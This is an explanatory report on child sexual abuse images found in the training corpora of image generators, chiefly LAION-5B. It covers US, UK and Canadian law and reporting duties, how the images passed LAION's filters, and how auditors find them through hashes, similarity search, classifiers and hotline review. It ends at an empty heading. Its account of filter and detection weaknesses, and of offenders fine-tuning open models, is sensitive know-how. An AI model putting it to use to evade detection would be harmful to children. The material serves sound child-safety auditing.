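# Illegal images in the training data of generative models: how they are found and whether the damage can be undone

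## What is in a training corpus, and who may handle illegal images?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned pictures, called the training corpus, which they usually gather by scraping, or automatically downloading pictures from the public web. Scraping also picks up some pictures that are a crime to possess. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that researchers had identified hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images used to train Stable Diffusion and other popular models.

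Contamination is the presence of illegal material in a training corpus and, by extension, its influence on a model trained on that corpus. It is difficult to deal with because most people, including most AI researchers, cannot legally look at the pictures they would need to find, and because deleting a picture does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

### How a model learns from captioned pictures

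Stable Diffusion and many of its successors are diffusion models. In training, the software takes one picture and its caption from the corpus and adds random noise to the picture. A neural network receives the noisy picture together with the caption and estimates the noise. The software compares this estimate with the noise that it really added, then changes the numbers inside the network slightly so that the error would be smaller next time. It repeats this across the whole corpus. In symbols, training looks for the numbers θ that make the average of

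‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

as small as possible, where ε is the added noise, x_t is the picture at noise level t, c is the caption and ε_θ is the network's estimate. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the network's estimates and the user's words as a guide.

The numbers θ are the model's weights, or parameters. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained small experimental models on 128-by-128-pixel face photographs, and even these models had 295 million weights each.

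Each training picture slightly changes many of a model's weights, and each weight reflects many pictures, so the weights file contains no separate record of a picture that a developer could simply look up and delete. A model can still memorise some pictures well enough to reproduce them closely. More often it learns what pictures with similar captions have in common, and it may then combine two things that appeared only separately in its training data, an ability called concept composition.

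Repairing a trained model is hard. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as one trained without the removed data, and the standard method is to retrain from scratch. Concept erasure takes less computation but is less strict. The developer edits the trained weights so that the model no longer depicts a named concept.

### Links, copies and weights

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses of pictures, each with a caption. The pictures stay on the servers that host them. A developer who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download the pictures, which creates a stored dataset.

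When a dataset is distributed as a list of links, its publisher may not be storing the illegal images at all. Removing a link protects people who download the new version of the list, but old versions still circulate, and developers keep the images they have already downloaded. Having the image removed from its server works for every copy of the list at once, though it also leaves downloaded images in place. The Stanford researchers took this route by reporting the addresses to child-protection organisations. The Stanford Internet Observatory concluded that open datasets are hard to clean and hard to stop from spreading because no central authority hosts the data. Links also stop working over time, so two developers who download from the same list a year apart end up with different corpora.

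A company can make a trained model available in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and offer an online service, which lets it screen requests and outputs and replace the model when it finds a fault. Or it can publish the weights for download, known as open weights, so that anyone can run and modify the model. The publisher then cannot see what people do with the copies. Kale and colleagues judge content moderation infeasible for open-weight models, and they trace most current AI-generated abusive material to openly released models.

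Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. An adapter, most commonly a LoRA, is a small file of weight changes that specialises a base model without replacing it. Both have many ordinary uses, but offenders also use them to adapt open models to produce CSAM.

### What counts as CSAM

CSAM means images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. American statutes still use the older term "child pornography". The definition in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* covers sexually explicit depictions in three situations:

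- The production of the image involved a real minor.
- The image is digital or computer-generated, and is or is "indistinguishable" from an image of a minor.
- Someone created or altered the image so that an identifiable minor appears in it.

"Indistinguishable" means that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image shows an actual minor. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings fall outside that test.

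The wording came from a constitutional dispute. A 1996 act covered even images that only appeared to show a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* recounts that the Supreme Court struck this down in 2002 to the extent that it banned pictures made without actual minors. In 2003 Congress replaced the 1996 wording with the narrower "indistinguishable". A separate obscenity statute, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, also covers computer-generated pictures.

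British law covers AI-generated images under the term "pseudo-photograph", which means an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM were therefore already illegal before the latest reforms, according to the UK government's factsheet on those reforms, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Canada has the widest definition of the three. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2025) covers pictures of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under eighteen, whether or not they look like photographs, and some written and audio material.

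A realistic AI-generated image can thus be criminal in all three countries. It still differs from a photograph of real abuse, which records a crime against a particular child who may be in danger now. An AI-generated image may show a person who doesn't exist, a real child whose ordinary photograph someone has altered, or a past victim whose abuse images an offender used for fine-tuning. Kale and colleagues add that generated images give police more material to sort through to find children who need rescue, and that partly edited photographs can make it hard to tell whether abuse is still going on. In this section, photographs of abuse matter chiefly as training data, and AI-generated images as possible model output.

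### The hotlines and their lists

A hotline is a body with authority to receive and verify reports of CSAM. The American hotline is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that runs a reporting channel called the CyberTipline. NCMEC reviews the reports companies send and makes each one available to police in the United States or abroad.

Its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), is one of the few organisations licensed to actively search for CSAM online, according to *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), a news item from the campaign group CARE. In 2025 the IWF confirmed that 311,610 reports contained or linked to CSAM, according to UK government figures.

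In Canada, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) has this role. Legal Line's *Obscenity and protecting children on the internet* describes it as a charity with its own tipline, Cybertip.ca. Regulations of the Government of Canada (2011) name C3P as the body to which internet companies report web addresses. C3P also confirmed matches for the Stanford researchers, who did not view the abuse images themselves.

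Material is known if a hotline or the police have verified and fingerprinted it, and novel otherwise. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that software computes from the image file. Hash matching compares an image's hash with a list of hashes of known material. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but a perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The best-known perceptual hash is Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

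Hashes let hotlines help others identify known illegal images without sharing the images themselves. Under the U.S. Code's *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements*, NCMEC may give companies hash values and web locations but not the images, and companies may use this information only to stop exploitation. Hash matching misses new material, however. Britain's border force, for instance, can scan a traveller's device against a police database of millions of known files in about 15 seconds without the officer seeing any image, but the UK government acknowledges that the scan will miss new material not yet in the database.

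### Who may hold, match, train and generate

Kale and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety technology nonprofit Thorn, describe the position of four groups from a mainly American viewpoint.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Receive hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
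| Train on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The exceptions for developers are narrow. In certain cases, a company may extract embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a picture) from CSAM it has detected on its own platform and use them to train detection tools. More direct use of the material requires a partnership with the police or a hotline, and hotlines can grant outside institutions limited, secure access to build such tools. The training that Kale and colleagues describe as lawful is for detection and prevention, and nothing in their account suggests that a hotline may train an image generator on the material it holds.

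The bottom row is the most restrictive. Hotlines have the material but cannot test what a generator can produce, while the police have the authority to test but, according to the paper, may lack the money or expertise. Developers generally avoid the test or use a proxy concept, a harmless stand-in for the illegal one. However, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced that ministers are to gain powers to designate authorised testers.

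Although developers are generally not allowed access to CSAM, American law requires a company that reports it to keep what it has reported. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) also gives NCMEC's contractors limited protection from lawsuits and prosecution, provided they encrypt the material, let as few employees as possible reach it and undergo a yearly security audit. The general rule is so strict that even victims needed similar protection, which the act gives to people who report images of their own abuse as children and send NCMEC a copy.

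Canada's written law is less absolute, allowing a defence for acts that have a legitimate purpose related to justice, science, medicine, education or art and pose no undue risk of harm to minors. This gives a researcher much less security than advance permission would, because the researcher would be raising the defence against a criminal charge.

### Duties to report and preserve

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a provider to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining "actual knowledge" of it. The provider has wide discretion over what the report includes. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For repeat failures, these maximums rise to $1 million and $850,000.

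A provider that files a report must also preserve its contents for one year, in a secure place and with limited staff access. The period was 90 days until the U.S. Congress extended it in May 2024. Providers may now keep the contents for longer if the purpose is to reduce or prevent online child exploitation.

It is less clear whether these duties cover a training corpus. Kale and colleagues treat both the companies that build AI systems and the platforms that host them as bound by the duties. The statute uses the term "provider", which in 2018 replaced "electronic communication service providers and remote computing service providers", according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*. The older phrase describes businesses that carry or store other people's data. A company with an online image generator plausibly fits that description, but a research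 group that only compiles a dataset fits it much less easily.

The British duty is newer and has a similar gap. Since 7 April 2026, services on which users share content have had to report any CSAM they detect to the National Crime Agency, unless they already report it to a foreign body such as NCMEC. Providers based abroad need to report only material with a link to the UK. Ofcom's guide, *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content*, refers to content present on the service, which seems to leave out a corpus on a developer's internal disks. Separately, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of possessing or supplying a model made or adapted to create CSAM, though the offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

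The Government of Canada's *An Act respecting the mandatory reporting of Internet child sexual abuse* (2025) requires an internet service provider to report to C3P any web address it learns of where CSAM may be publicly available, and to notify the police if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used its service for an offence. The preservation period has been 21 days. Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* explains that Bill C-16 would raise it to 12 months. Salloum (2025), in a law firm's commentary titled *Bill C-16*, reads the bill as also making clear that the duties apply to all types of internet service. Neither change was in force in late June 2026.

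Neither the American nor the British duty to report requires anyone to search for illegal images. The US statute states that providers need not search, screen or scan, and Ofcom tells services that the duty to report does not oblige them to detect. NCMEC's *Briefly* urges services that store, transmit or create images, including generative AI services, to use hash matching and classifiers, but concedes that this is voluntary and practice varies widely. A developer who never checks a corpus may therefore never gain the knowledge that triggers the American duty.

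## How do abusive images enter web-scraped corpora?

LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a nonprofit that publishes free datasets for machine learning. Its largest, LAION-5B, has about 5.85 billion entries. LAION documented in unusual detail how it built the dataset, so researchers can trace the path of an abuse image from a web page into a trained model and see where someone could have stopped it.

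### The web page

Some abuse images start on criminal sites, but the Stanford Internet Observatory also traced known CSAM in LAION-5B to mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. These sites publish what their users upload, and those that use hash matching can block only known material. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), one social network sent NCMEC more than 21 million reports in 2022. That figure counts what the company detected, not what a crawler could have reached, but it shows that offenders use ordinary platforms.

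Adult sites add the problem of age, because often neither a visitor nor a program can tell whether the person in a picture is seventeen or eighteen. LAION's software did not exclude such sites. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensics researcher at Purdue University with police authority to handle CSAM, told 404 Media that she will not scrape even an adults-only forum for her research, because she cannot verify the ages of the people pictured.

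### The crawl and the links

LAION took its image links from Common Crawl rather than crawling the web itself. Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive that has copied public web pages since 2008 and releases a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that a recent snapshot covered around 3 billion pages. LAION's software searched the archive's metadata for every image link that came with alt text, the short description that a web page supplies for blind readers and for cases where the picture fails to load. The software used the alt text as the caption and skipped images without it, so any abuse images that lacked alt text were excluded by chance.

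Common Crawl stays away from websites whose owners tell crawlers to do so, but the owners have to ask. In *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023), Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, argued that the duty to check and filter the material lay with LAION.

LAION could have compared the links with a hotline's list of known addresses, but this would probably have caught very little. When LAION (2024) eventually did this with hashed addresses from the IWF, it found one match. Offenders' pages move and disappear, and the same picture can appear at many addresses.

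### The first download

LAION had to download each picture to test whether the caption fitted it. About 300 small rented machines did most of this work, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Volunteers also crawled image-caption pairs and ran software on their own computers. Schuhmann (2021) thanked friends and relatives "that did not know what they were helping with" in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, the announcement of an earlier, smaller dataset. Some of these people's machines may well have handled illegal images.

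The best chance to stop a known abuse image came when LAION's software had the image file and could have checked its perceptual hash against a hotline's list. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that with help from a child-safety organisation LAION could have removed every known image during the crawl. The checks that Schuhmann and colleagues describe at this stage instead discarded captions under five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, and files that were oversized, redundant or possibly malicious.

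### The caption filter

Next came a filter for agreement between picture and caption. It relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a text into two embeddings, which point in similar directions if the text fits the picture. For a picture embedding u and a text embedding v, the software computed the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and deleted English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs.

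The filter that compared images with their captions removed far more than any other step, but it did not check whether images were legal. An accurately captioned abuse image could pass as easily as an accurately captioned holiday photograph. If anything, the filter favoured illegal images that a model could learn from, because it discarded those with unrelated captions.

### The safety filters

After the Stanford findings, LAION (2023) said that it had applied "rigorous filters" for illegal content before release, and referred readers to the 2021 announcement. The procedure that Schuhmann set out there also used CLIP:

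1. The software compared each picture with a list of category names, some of them sexual, and tagged it as explicit, unsure or unlikely to be explicit.
2. If the tag was "explicit" or "unsure", the software deleted the pair when its caption contained words related to children or teenagers.
3. It also deleted such a pair when the picture itself came close to categories related to minors.

The software therefore removed an abuse image only if it recognised the picture as possibly sexual and also recognised a child in the caption or the picture. It never ran the checks for children on pictures tagged "unlikely".

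LAION's own quality check gives some idea of how often the tags failed. The team checked 3,456 samples by hand and found 12 explicit pictures, 8 of which the tags had missed. The tags had also wrongly flagged 73 harmless pictures. Schuhmann concluded that explicit pictures were rare enough, at under 1%, "to make this not an issue". Twelve pictures are too few for a reliable error rate, but if the sample was typical, a dataset of 413 million pairs contained nearly a million explicit pictures that the tags had missed.

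Thiel also objected to the choice of words. Some made sense, but others were legal terms that an offender would not use in a caption and that CLIP had no basis for associating with a picture.

The LAION-5B team wanted every component to be open source, so it trained a new classifier for sexual content instead of using an existing commercial one. In a test, the first version recognised about 96% of explicit pictures and wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless ones. The team then replaced it with a simpler model built on CLIP. Both versions sorted pictures by how sexual they were, not by the age of the person shown.

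The team used CLIP embeddings to find and delete pictures it judged illegal. It kept lawful explicit pictures, which made up about 3% of the dataset, or about 175 million entries, and tagged them so that users could decide whether to use them. The team said it wanted to encourage research on how to curate datasets. Under this policy, if the software mistook an abuse image for adult pornography, the image stayed in the dataset with a tag.

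### What LAION knew

LAION's leaders knew that their filters might fail. Schuhmann wrote in 2021 that LAION could not guarantee that Common Crawl was free of illegal content. That year its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in the project's public chat that distributing links to such images might itself be illegal. Vencu added that LAION had tried to remove them, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

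Warnings from users had little effect either. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, the platform that distributed the list. 404 Media found that a LAION engineer replied seven months later. The link was dead by then, but the engineer removed the entry because of its caption. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, however, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

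Neither side could settle the matter, because looking for the images was illegal for almost everyone involved. The formal reviews did not settle it either. The University of Washington told the team the work did not need ethics board approval because the data were public and the researchers did not intervene with the people shown. The ethics review at NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, found no serious issues.

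### Publication, second download and training

LAION began releasing the list in March 2022. Each row has an image's web address, caption, dimensions, similarity score and safety tags. Hugging Face scans its users' uploads, but the uploaded list contained no images to scan.

Schuhmann and colleagues warned that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the dataset as it was. But their licence did not prohibit commercial use, and they wrote in an appendix to the same paper that the tags gave "confidence" that a generator trained on the data would not produce "unexpectedly unsafe images". Stability AI, which co-funded the dataset, later used it for Stable Diffusion.

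A developer can download all the pictures on the list in a week, using ten machines and LAION's free tool. Once the files are downloaded, the developer could run the hash check that LAION left out. Without that check, the illegal pictures that were still online remain in the developer's copy. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they "took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

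The last chance to keep abusive images out comes when the developer chooses what to train on. Leaving out everything tagged as explicit would have removed most of the CSAM that Thiel later found, but according to Thiel, the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad cross-section that included tagged pictures. Stability AI replied that its own models used a filtered subset and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. Google was more careful with its first Imagen model, which it had trained partly on LAION-400M. Its developers were not looking for CSAM when they audited that dataset, but they found pornography and racist slurs and kept the model private as a result.

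### Datasets that collect nudity on purpose

Sexual pictures entered LAION-5B as a by-product of collecting everything, but some research datasets consist largely of such pictures because they are used to train programs that detect nudity. One of these datasets, NudeNet, contains more than 700,000 pictures from the internet and has been available for researchers to download since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that NudeNet contained CSAM too. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, more than 120 of the pictures showed identified or known victims, and over 250 academic works had used or cited the dataset.

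Relative to dataset size, this is about a thousand times the rate of externally confirmed images in LAION-5B. The auditors searched the two collections in different ways, so the ratio is rough, but we would expect a large gap because people who gather nude pictures take them from the places where abuse images and pictures of uncertain age are most common. A small dataset is easier to check by hand, but an ordinary researcher who checks this kind of material can't reliably judge age and takes a serious legal risk.

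LAION did something similar when it built a new classifier to make LAION-5B safer. It drew training examples from LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, by searching for pictures close to sexual keywords, and ended up with more than 200,000 in the most explicit photographic category. This concentrated the riskiest part of LAION-400M, and the team does not mention hash matching in its account of this step.

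### Copies, subsets and successors

Few developers use all of LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion was trained on its English-language subset and on smaller subsets that LAION had selected for high resolution or high aesthetic scores. These selections don't check whether an image is legal, so an abuse image with a high enough resolution or score stays in the subset.

Duplicates make this worse. For LAION-400M, the software treated two entries as the same only if both the web address and the caption matched, so a picture that appeared on five sites could enter the dataset five times. A victim whose images had circulated widely could appear many times.

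New datasets can also inherit abusive images from old ones. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 103.8 million pictures, mostly from LAION's English part and COYO, another large collection drawn from Common Crawl. The researchers removed 1.29 million LAION pictures that were missing from the safe version of Re-LAION-5B, LAION's cleaned release. Most of those were presumably lawful, since the safe version also leaves out ordinary explicit material. COYO had no equivalent cleaned list, and the only safety steps the paper describes for its pictures are classifiers and a small manual check. A picture removed from the LAION part could therefore remain in the dataset if COYO also had it and the classifiers missed it.

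DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pictures released in 2023, comes from the same archive as LAION-5B and overlaps substantially with it. Its makers discarded pictures that their classifiers flagged as explicit, whereas LAION had mostly just tagged them. But at this scale, even a small error rate means many missed pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that CommonPool's face-blurring software missed at least 100 million real faces. It also reports that the DataComp datasets have been downloaded 2.2 million times.

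### Dead links

The faster the links in a list die, the more two downloads of that list will differ. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tested were dead. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that only 76% of the links in a DataComp crawl survived the download stage.

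Illegal pictures probably disappear from the web faster than others, because hotlines work to have them taken down. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked in late 2023 were offline, and the team had concentrated on the entries most likely to be illegal. A copy of LAION-5B downloaded in 2022 is therefore likely to contain more CSAM than one downloaded today. Deleting a picture from its original website keeps it out of later downloads only, although Schuhmann and colleagues told people who found sensitive pictures of themselves that this would "automatically" remove the picture from LAION-5B.

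Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a working link can return a different picture from the one the dataset's maker saw, and that most large datasets had no way to detect this. They recommended publishing a cryptographic hash for every picture, so that a downloader can reject any that have changed. LAION computed such hashes in early 2023 to protect the dataset against tampering. A year later it compared the same hashes with the hotlines' lists to find illegal entries, without anyone at LAION having to open a link.

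## How can auditors find images they may not look at?

Auditors who check a training corpus for CSAM have to search billions of images without opening the suspected ones. They use software to flag candidates, which a hotline then reviews. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods to search LAION-5B: cryptographic hashes, perceptual hashes, nearest-neighbour search and classifiers. Hashes can find only known material. Nearest-neighbour search and classifiers can also find new material, but they flag many lawful images.

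Possessing illegal images is a crime, as is viewing them, so auditors cannot avoid the legal problem by leaving the files unopened. If a program downloads an illegal picture to test it, the picture is on the auditor's computer even if nobody opens it. It therefore matters whether a method requires the picture itself or only numbers that someone has already computed from it.

### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash has a fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256), and two different files practically never have the same one. A match therefore means the corpus contains an exact copy of a file that a hotline has already reviewed. False matches come mainly from mistakes in the hotline's list.

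The comparison is quick because the software only looks up strings in a table. If a dataset's makers stored a hash for each entry, as LAION did, auditors can check even the entries whose links no longer work.

Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies, and few copies on the web are exact. Websites routinely recompress and resize uploaded pictures, so five copies of a photograph on five sites may have five different hashes, and the hotline may hold only one of them. Download tools for training corpora also often shrink each picture before saving it, so a developer who hashes the saved files will match almost nothing on any list. The tool has to compute the hash before it resizes the picture. An audit that used only cryptographic hashes and found nothing is weak evidence that a corpus is clean.

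### Altered copies

To compute a perceptual hash, software first throws away detail. Typically it shrinks the picture to a small standard size, drops the colour and records the broad pattern of light and dark as a string of bits or numbers. Copies of one photograph therefore get nearly the same string. For strings of bits, the software measures how far apart two hashes a and b are by the Hamming distance:

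d(a, b) = the number of positions at which a and b differ

It reports a match if d(a, b) is at most a threshold t. A higher threshold catches more heavily altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures with a similar pattern.

Chance matches are a bigger problem in a training corpus than on a single traveller's phone. Comparing 5 billion pictures with a list of 5 million hashes gives 25 quadrillion pairs, so even a tiny chance of coincidence per pair can produce false matches. Auditors therefore have reason to keep the threshold strict and to treat a perceptual match as a candidate until a hotline has confirmed it.

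An auditor needs both a matching program and a list to match against. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, warns that not every supplier provides both. PhotoDNA is available to eligible companies through the Tech Coalition, an industry association, and Meta has a matching program called PDQ. NCMEC supplies lists, and the IWF runs a matching service for small firms. Getting started has been difficult. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a post from a nonprofit that makes free moderation software, describes scarce documentation and unclear procedures for getting access.

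NCMEC keeps separate lists for known CSAM, "exploitative content" and AI-generated CSAM. An exploitative image may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, so a count of matches means little unless the auditor says which list the images were matched against.

A stored cryptographic hash can be checked without the picture, but someone has to download the picture to compute a new perceptual hash. An auditor who has only a list of links can avoid downloading the pictures by sending the links to a body that may lawfully fetch them and that returns only the result for each link.

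### Neighbours of a confirmed image

Nearest-neighbour search starts from a picture that a hotline has confirmed and looks for others like it. The software computes the cosine similarity between that picture's embedding and the embedding of every other picture in the corpus, then lists the k most similar pictures. If each embedding has 768 numbers, searching 5 billion pictures takes about 4 trillion multiplications, which is not much for a research group. Most search software reduces this work by using an index that finds nearly all of the closest pictures without checking every one.

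An embedding represents what a picture shows, while a perceptual hash represents its pattern of light and dark. Two photographs from the same series, taken a minute apart from different angles, can have unrelated perceptual hashes but similar embeddings, so a search for nearby embeddings can lead from a known image to one not previously identified. Once a hotline confirms a neighbouring image, the auditor can repeat the search from that image, and continue this way until no new ones turn up.

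An auditor can search the corpus without the pictures if somebody computed their embeddings when it was built. The search can even find entries whose pictures have gone offline, although nobody can confirm those unless a copy survives.

A similarity search needs at least one confirmed image to start from, and it will miss abuse images that resemble none of the starting images. It also returns many lawful pictures, because a general-purpose embedding captures setting, pose and style as well as the features that make an image illegal. Adult pornography or an ordinary photograph of a child in a similar room can lie close to an abuse image, so no fixed similarity threshold separates the illegal pictures from the rest.

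An auditor can also learn little from the results about the corpus as a whole. If a hotline confirms that 50 of the 1,000 nearest neighbours are illegal, the auditor cannot conclude that 5% of the other images in the corpus are too, because the search targeted the images most likely to be illegal.

### Classifiers for novel material

A classifier needs no starting image. It is a model trained on examples of CSAM and of lawful pictures, and it gives each new picture a score, usually between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold and treats every picture that scores above it as a candidate. Three numbers describe how well this works:

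- Recall is the share of illegal pictures that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of lawful pictures that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are illegal.

Thorn, the child-safety nonprofit, sells a classifier for screening image and video training datasets as well as the inputs and outputs of finished models. Google's Content Safety API ranks pictures by how urgently someone should review them. *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a product that the moderation company Hive developed with Thorn, describes how the software turns a picture into an embedding, permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding. Hive thus avoids storing CSAM, but the customer must still have the picture to send it.

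The legal limits on access make classifiers hard to build and test. Kale and colleagues point out that no standard evaluation datasets exist, so buyers have no common test for comparing products. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* adds a commercial reason for the lack of published results. Makers of general AI models compete for users and gain trust by documenting their products, but suppliers of child-safety tools have felt little pressure to do the same because their market is so concentrated.

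Classifiers also have to estimate age from appearance, whereas the police may have already identified the victim in a known image and confirmed their age.

At least one large developer uses these methods on training data. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company detects and removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed material to the authorities. It does not give the number of images found or the shares found by hash matching and by classifiers.

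### How a hotline confirms a match

Suppose that an outside researcher has a list of candidates. Confirmation then works roughly like this:

1. The researcher sends the hotline the web addresses or hashes of the candidates, not the pictures.
2. The hotline compares them with its records. If a cryptographic hash matches, its analysts or the police have already judged that exact file, and nobody needs to view it again.
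3. For the remaining candidates, an analyst with legal authority retrieves the picture, if it is still online, and judges it against the law.
4. The hotline tells the researcher which candidates it has confirmed. It can also add their hashes to its list, ask the websites to remove the pictures and alert the police if a child may be in danger.

The researcher ends up with a count but has no way to check it by eye.

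A candidate that the hotline doesn't confirm may still be illegal. The link may be dead, the person's age may be unclear, or the hotline may not have had time to look. Whether an image is confirmed can also depend on the country, since a Canadian analyst applies a wider definition than an American one. The number of confirmed images is therefore best read as a minimum.

Analysts' time is scarce, and the work can harm them. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks of exposure. An auditor who sends a hotline a long list of poor candidates takes time its analysts could spend on reports of children in danger now.

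### One illegal picture in a million

The length of that list depends mostly on how rare the illegal pictures are. In an invented example, an auditor runs a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate on a corpus of 5 billion pictures, about the size of LAION-5B, of which 5,000 are illegal.

The classifier finds 4,500 of the illegal pictures and misses 500. It also flags 0.1% of the 4,999,995,000 lawful pictures, or about 5 million. Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. In general, if p is the share of illegal pictures in the corpus, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

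precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

If one image in a million is illegal (p), the false-positive rate (f) would have to fall to about 0.00009%, or fewer than one false alarm per million lawful pictures, before half of the flags were correct. On a service where one upload in a thousand is illegal, about 47% of the original classifier's flags would be correct.

One analyst spending ten seconds on each picture would need about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work, to check the 5 million flags. There would also be about sixteen times as many flags as reports the IWF confirmed in 2025.

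False alarms are a much smaller problem for a developer who only wants to clean the corpus. Deleting every flagged picture unseen would remove 90% of the illegal pictures but only 0.1% of the data. However, nobody would learn how many of the deleted pictures were illegal, no hotline would receive a report, and the originals would stay online. An unreviewed flag with a one-in-1,100 chance of being right is also a weak basis for the "actual knowledge" that triggers the American duty to report.

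### Sampling and staged filters

Auditors can shorten the list by setting a stricter threshold, or by first running a filter that needs little compute and using the classifier only on what remains. General content moderation already works this second way. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a moderation model that takes too much time and compute to run on everything, so the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what such a model should assess.

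Suppose that the first filter in the example looks for sexual content and keeps 3% of the corpus, including 95% of the illegal pictures. The classifier then has 150 million pictures to check instead of 5 billion. The table compares the options, again with invented rates.

| Procedure | Illegal pictures found | Lawful pictures flagged | Flags per illegal picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the whole corpus | 4,500 | 5 million | 1,112 |
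| Stricter threshold (60% recall, 0.001% false positives) | 3,000 | 50,000 | 18 |
| Sexual-content filter, then classifier | 4,275 | 150,000 | 36 |
| The same, with 1% false positives among sexual pictures | 4,275 | 1.5 million | 352 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. The 0.1% false-positive rate is an average over the whole corpus, including holiday snaps and product photographs, but a CSAM classifier makes most of its mistakes on pictures that resemble CSAM. A sexual-content filter would keep those pictures. If all 5 million false alarms were sexual pictures, the filter would save computing time, but analysts would have just as many false alarms to review. Using two stages helps most when they make different kinds of mistakes.

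Each stage also misses some illegal pictures, and those the first filter discards never reach the classifier. The 95% in the example may be too high. In LAION's small hand check, its tags caught only a third of the explicit pictures. A first filter that did no better with illegal pictures would leave only about 1,500 for the classifier to find. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used detectors of sexual and other unsafe pictures. The detectors wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in scenes of ordinary daily life. They also tended to make mistakes on pictures of younger people, a serious weakness in a filter meant to help find pictures of children.

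An auditor who only needs to know how many illegal pictures there are can use sampling. Instead of sending the hotline all 5 million flagged pictures, the auditor could send a random 20,000, which would take one analyst about 56 hours to check. On average, 18 of them would be illegal. Scaling up gives an estimate of 4,500 illegal pictures among all those flagged, with a standard error of roughly a quarter of that number. The auditor can make the estimate more precise by drawing more of the sample from pictures with high scores and correcting for this in the calculation.

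Counting the pictures that the classifier missed is much harder. The 500 missed pictures lie among nearly 5 billion unflagged ones, so a random sample of a million would most likely contain none. Sampling the whole corpus doesn't help much either. If an auditor checked 3 million random pictures and found nothing illegal, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of illegal pictures would be one in a million, or 5,000 in the whole corpus.

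The auditor could instead estimate the classifier's recall by checking what share of the hash-matched images it flags. This estimate is probably too high, because the classifier's developer may have trained it on some of those images. Recall is likely to be lower on previously unknown images, which are the reason for using a classifier at all.

### OpenAI's classifier of November 2026

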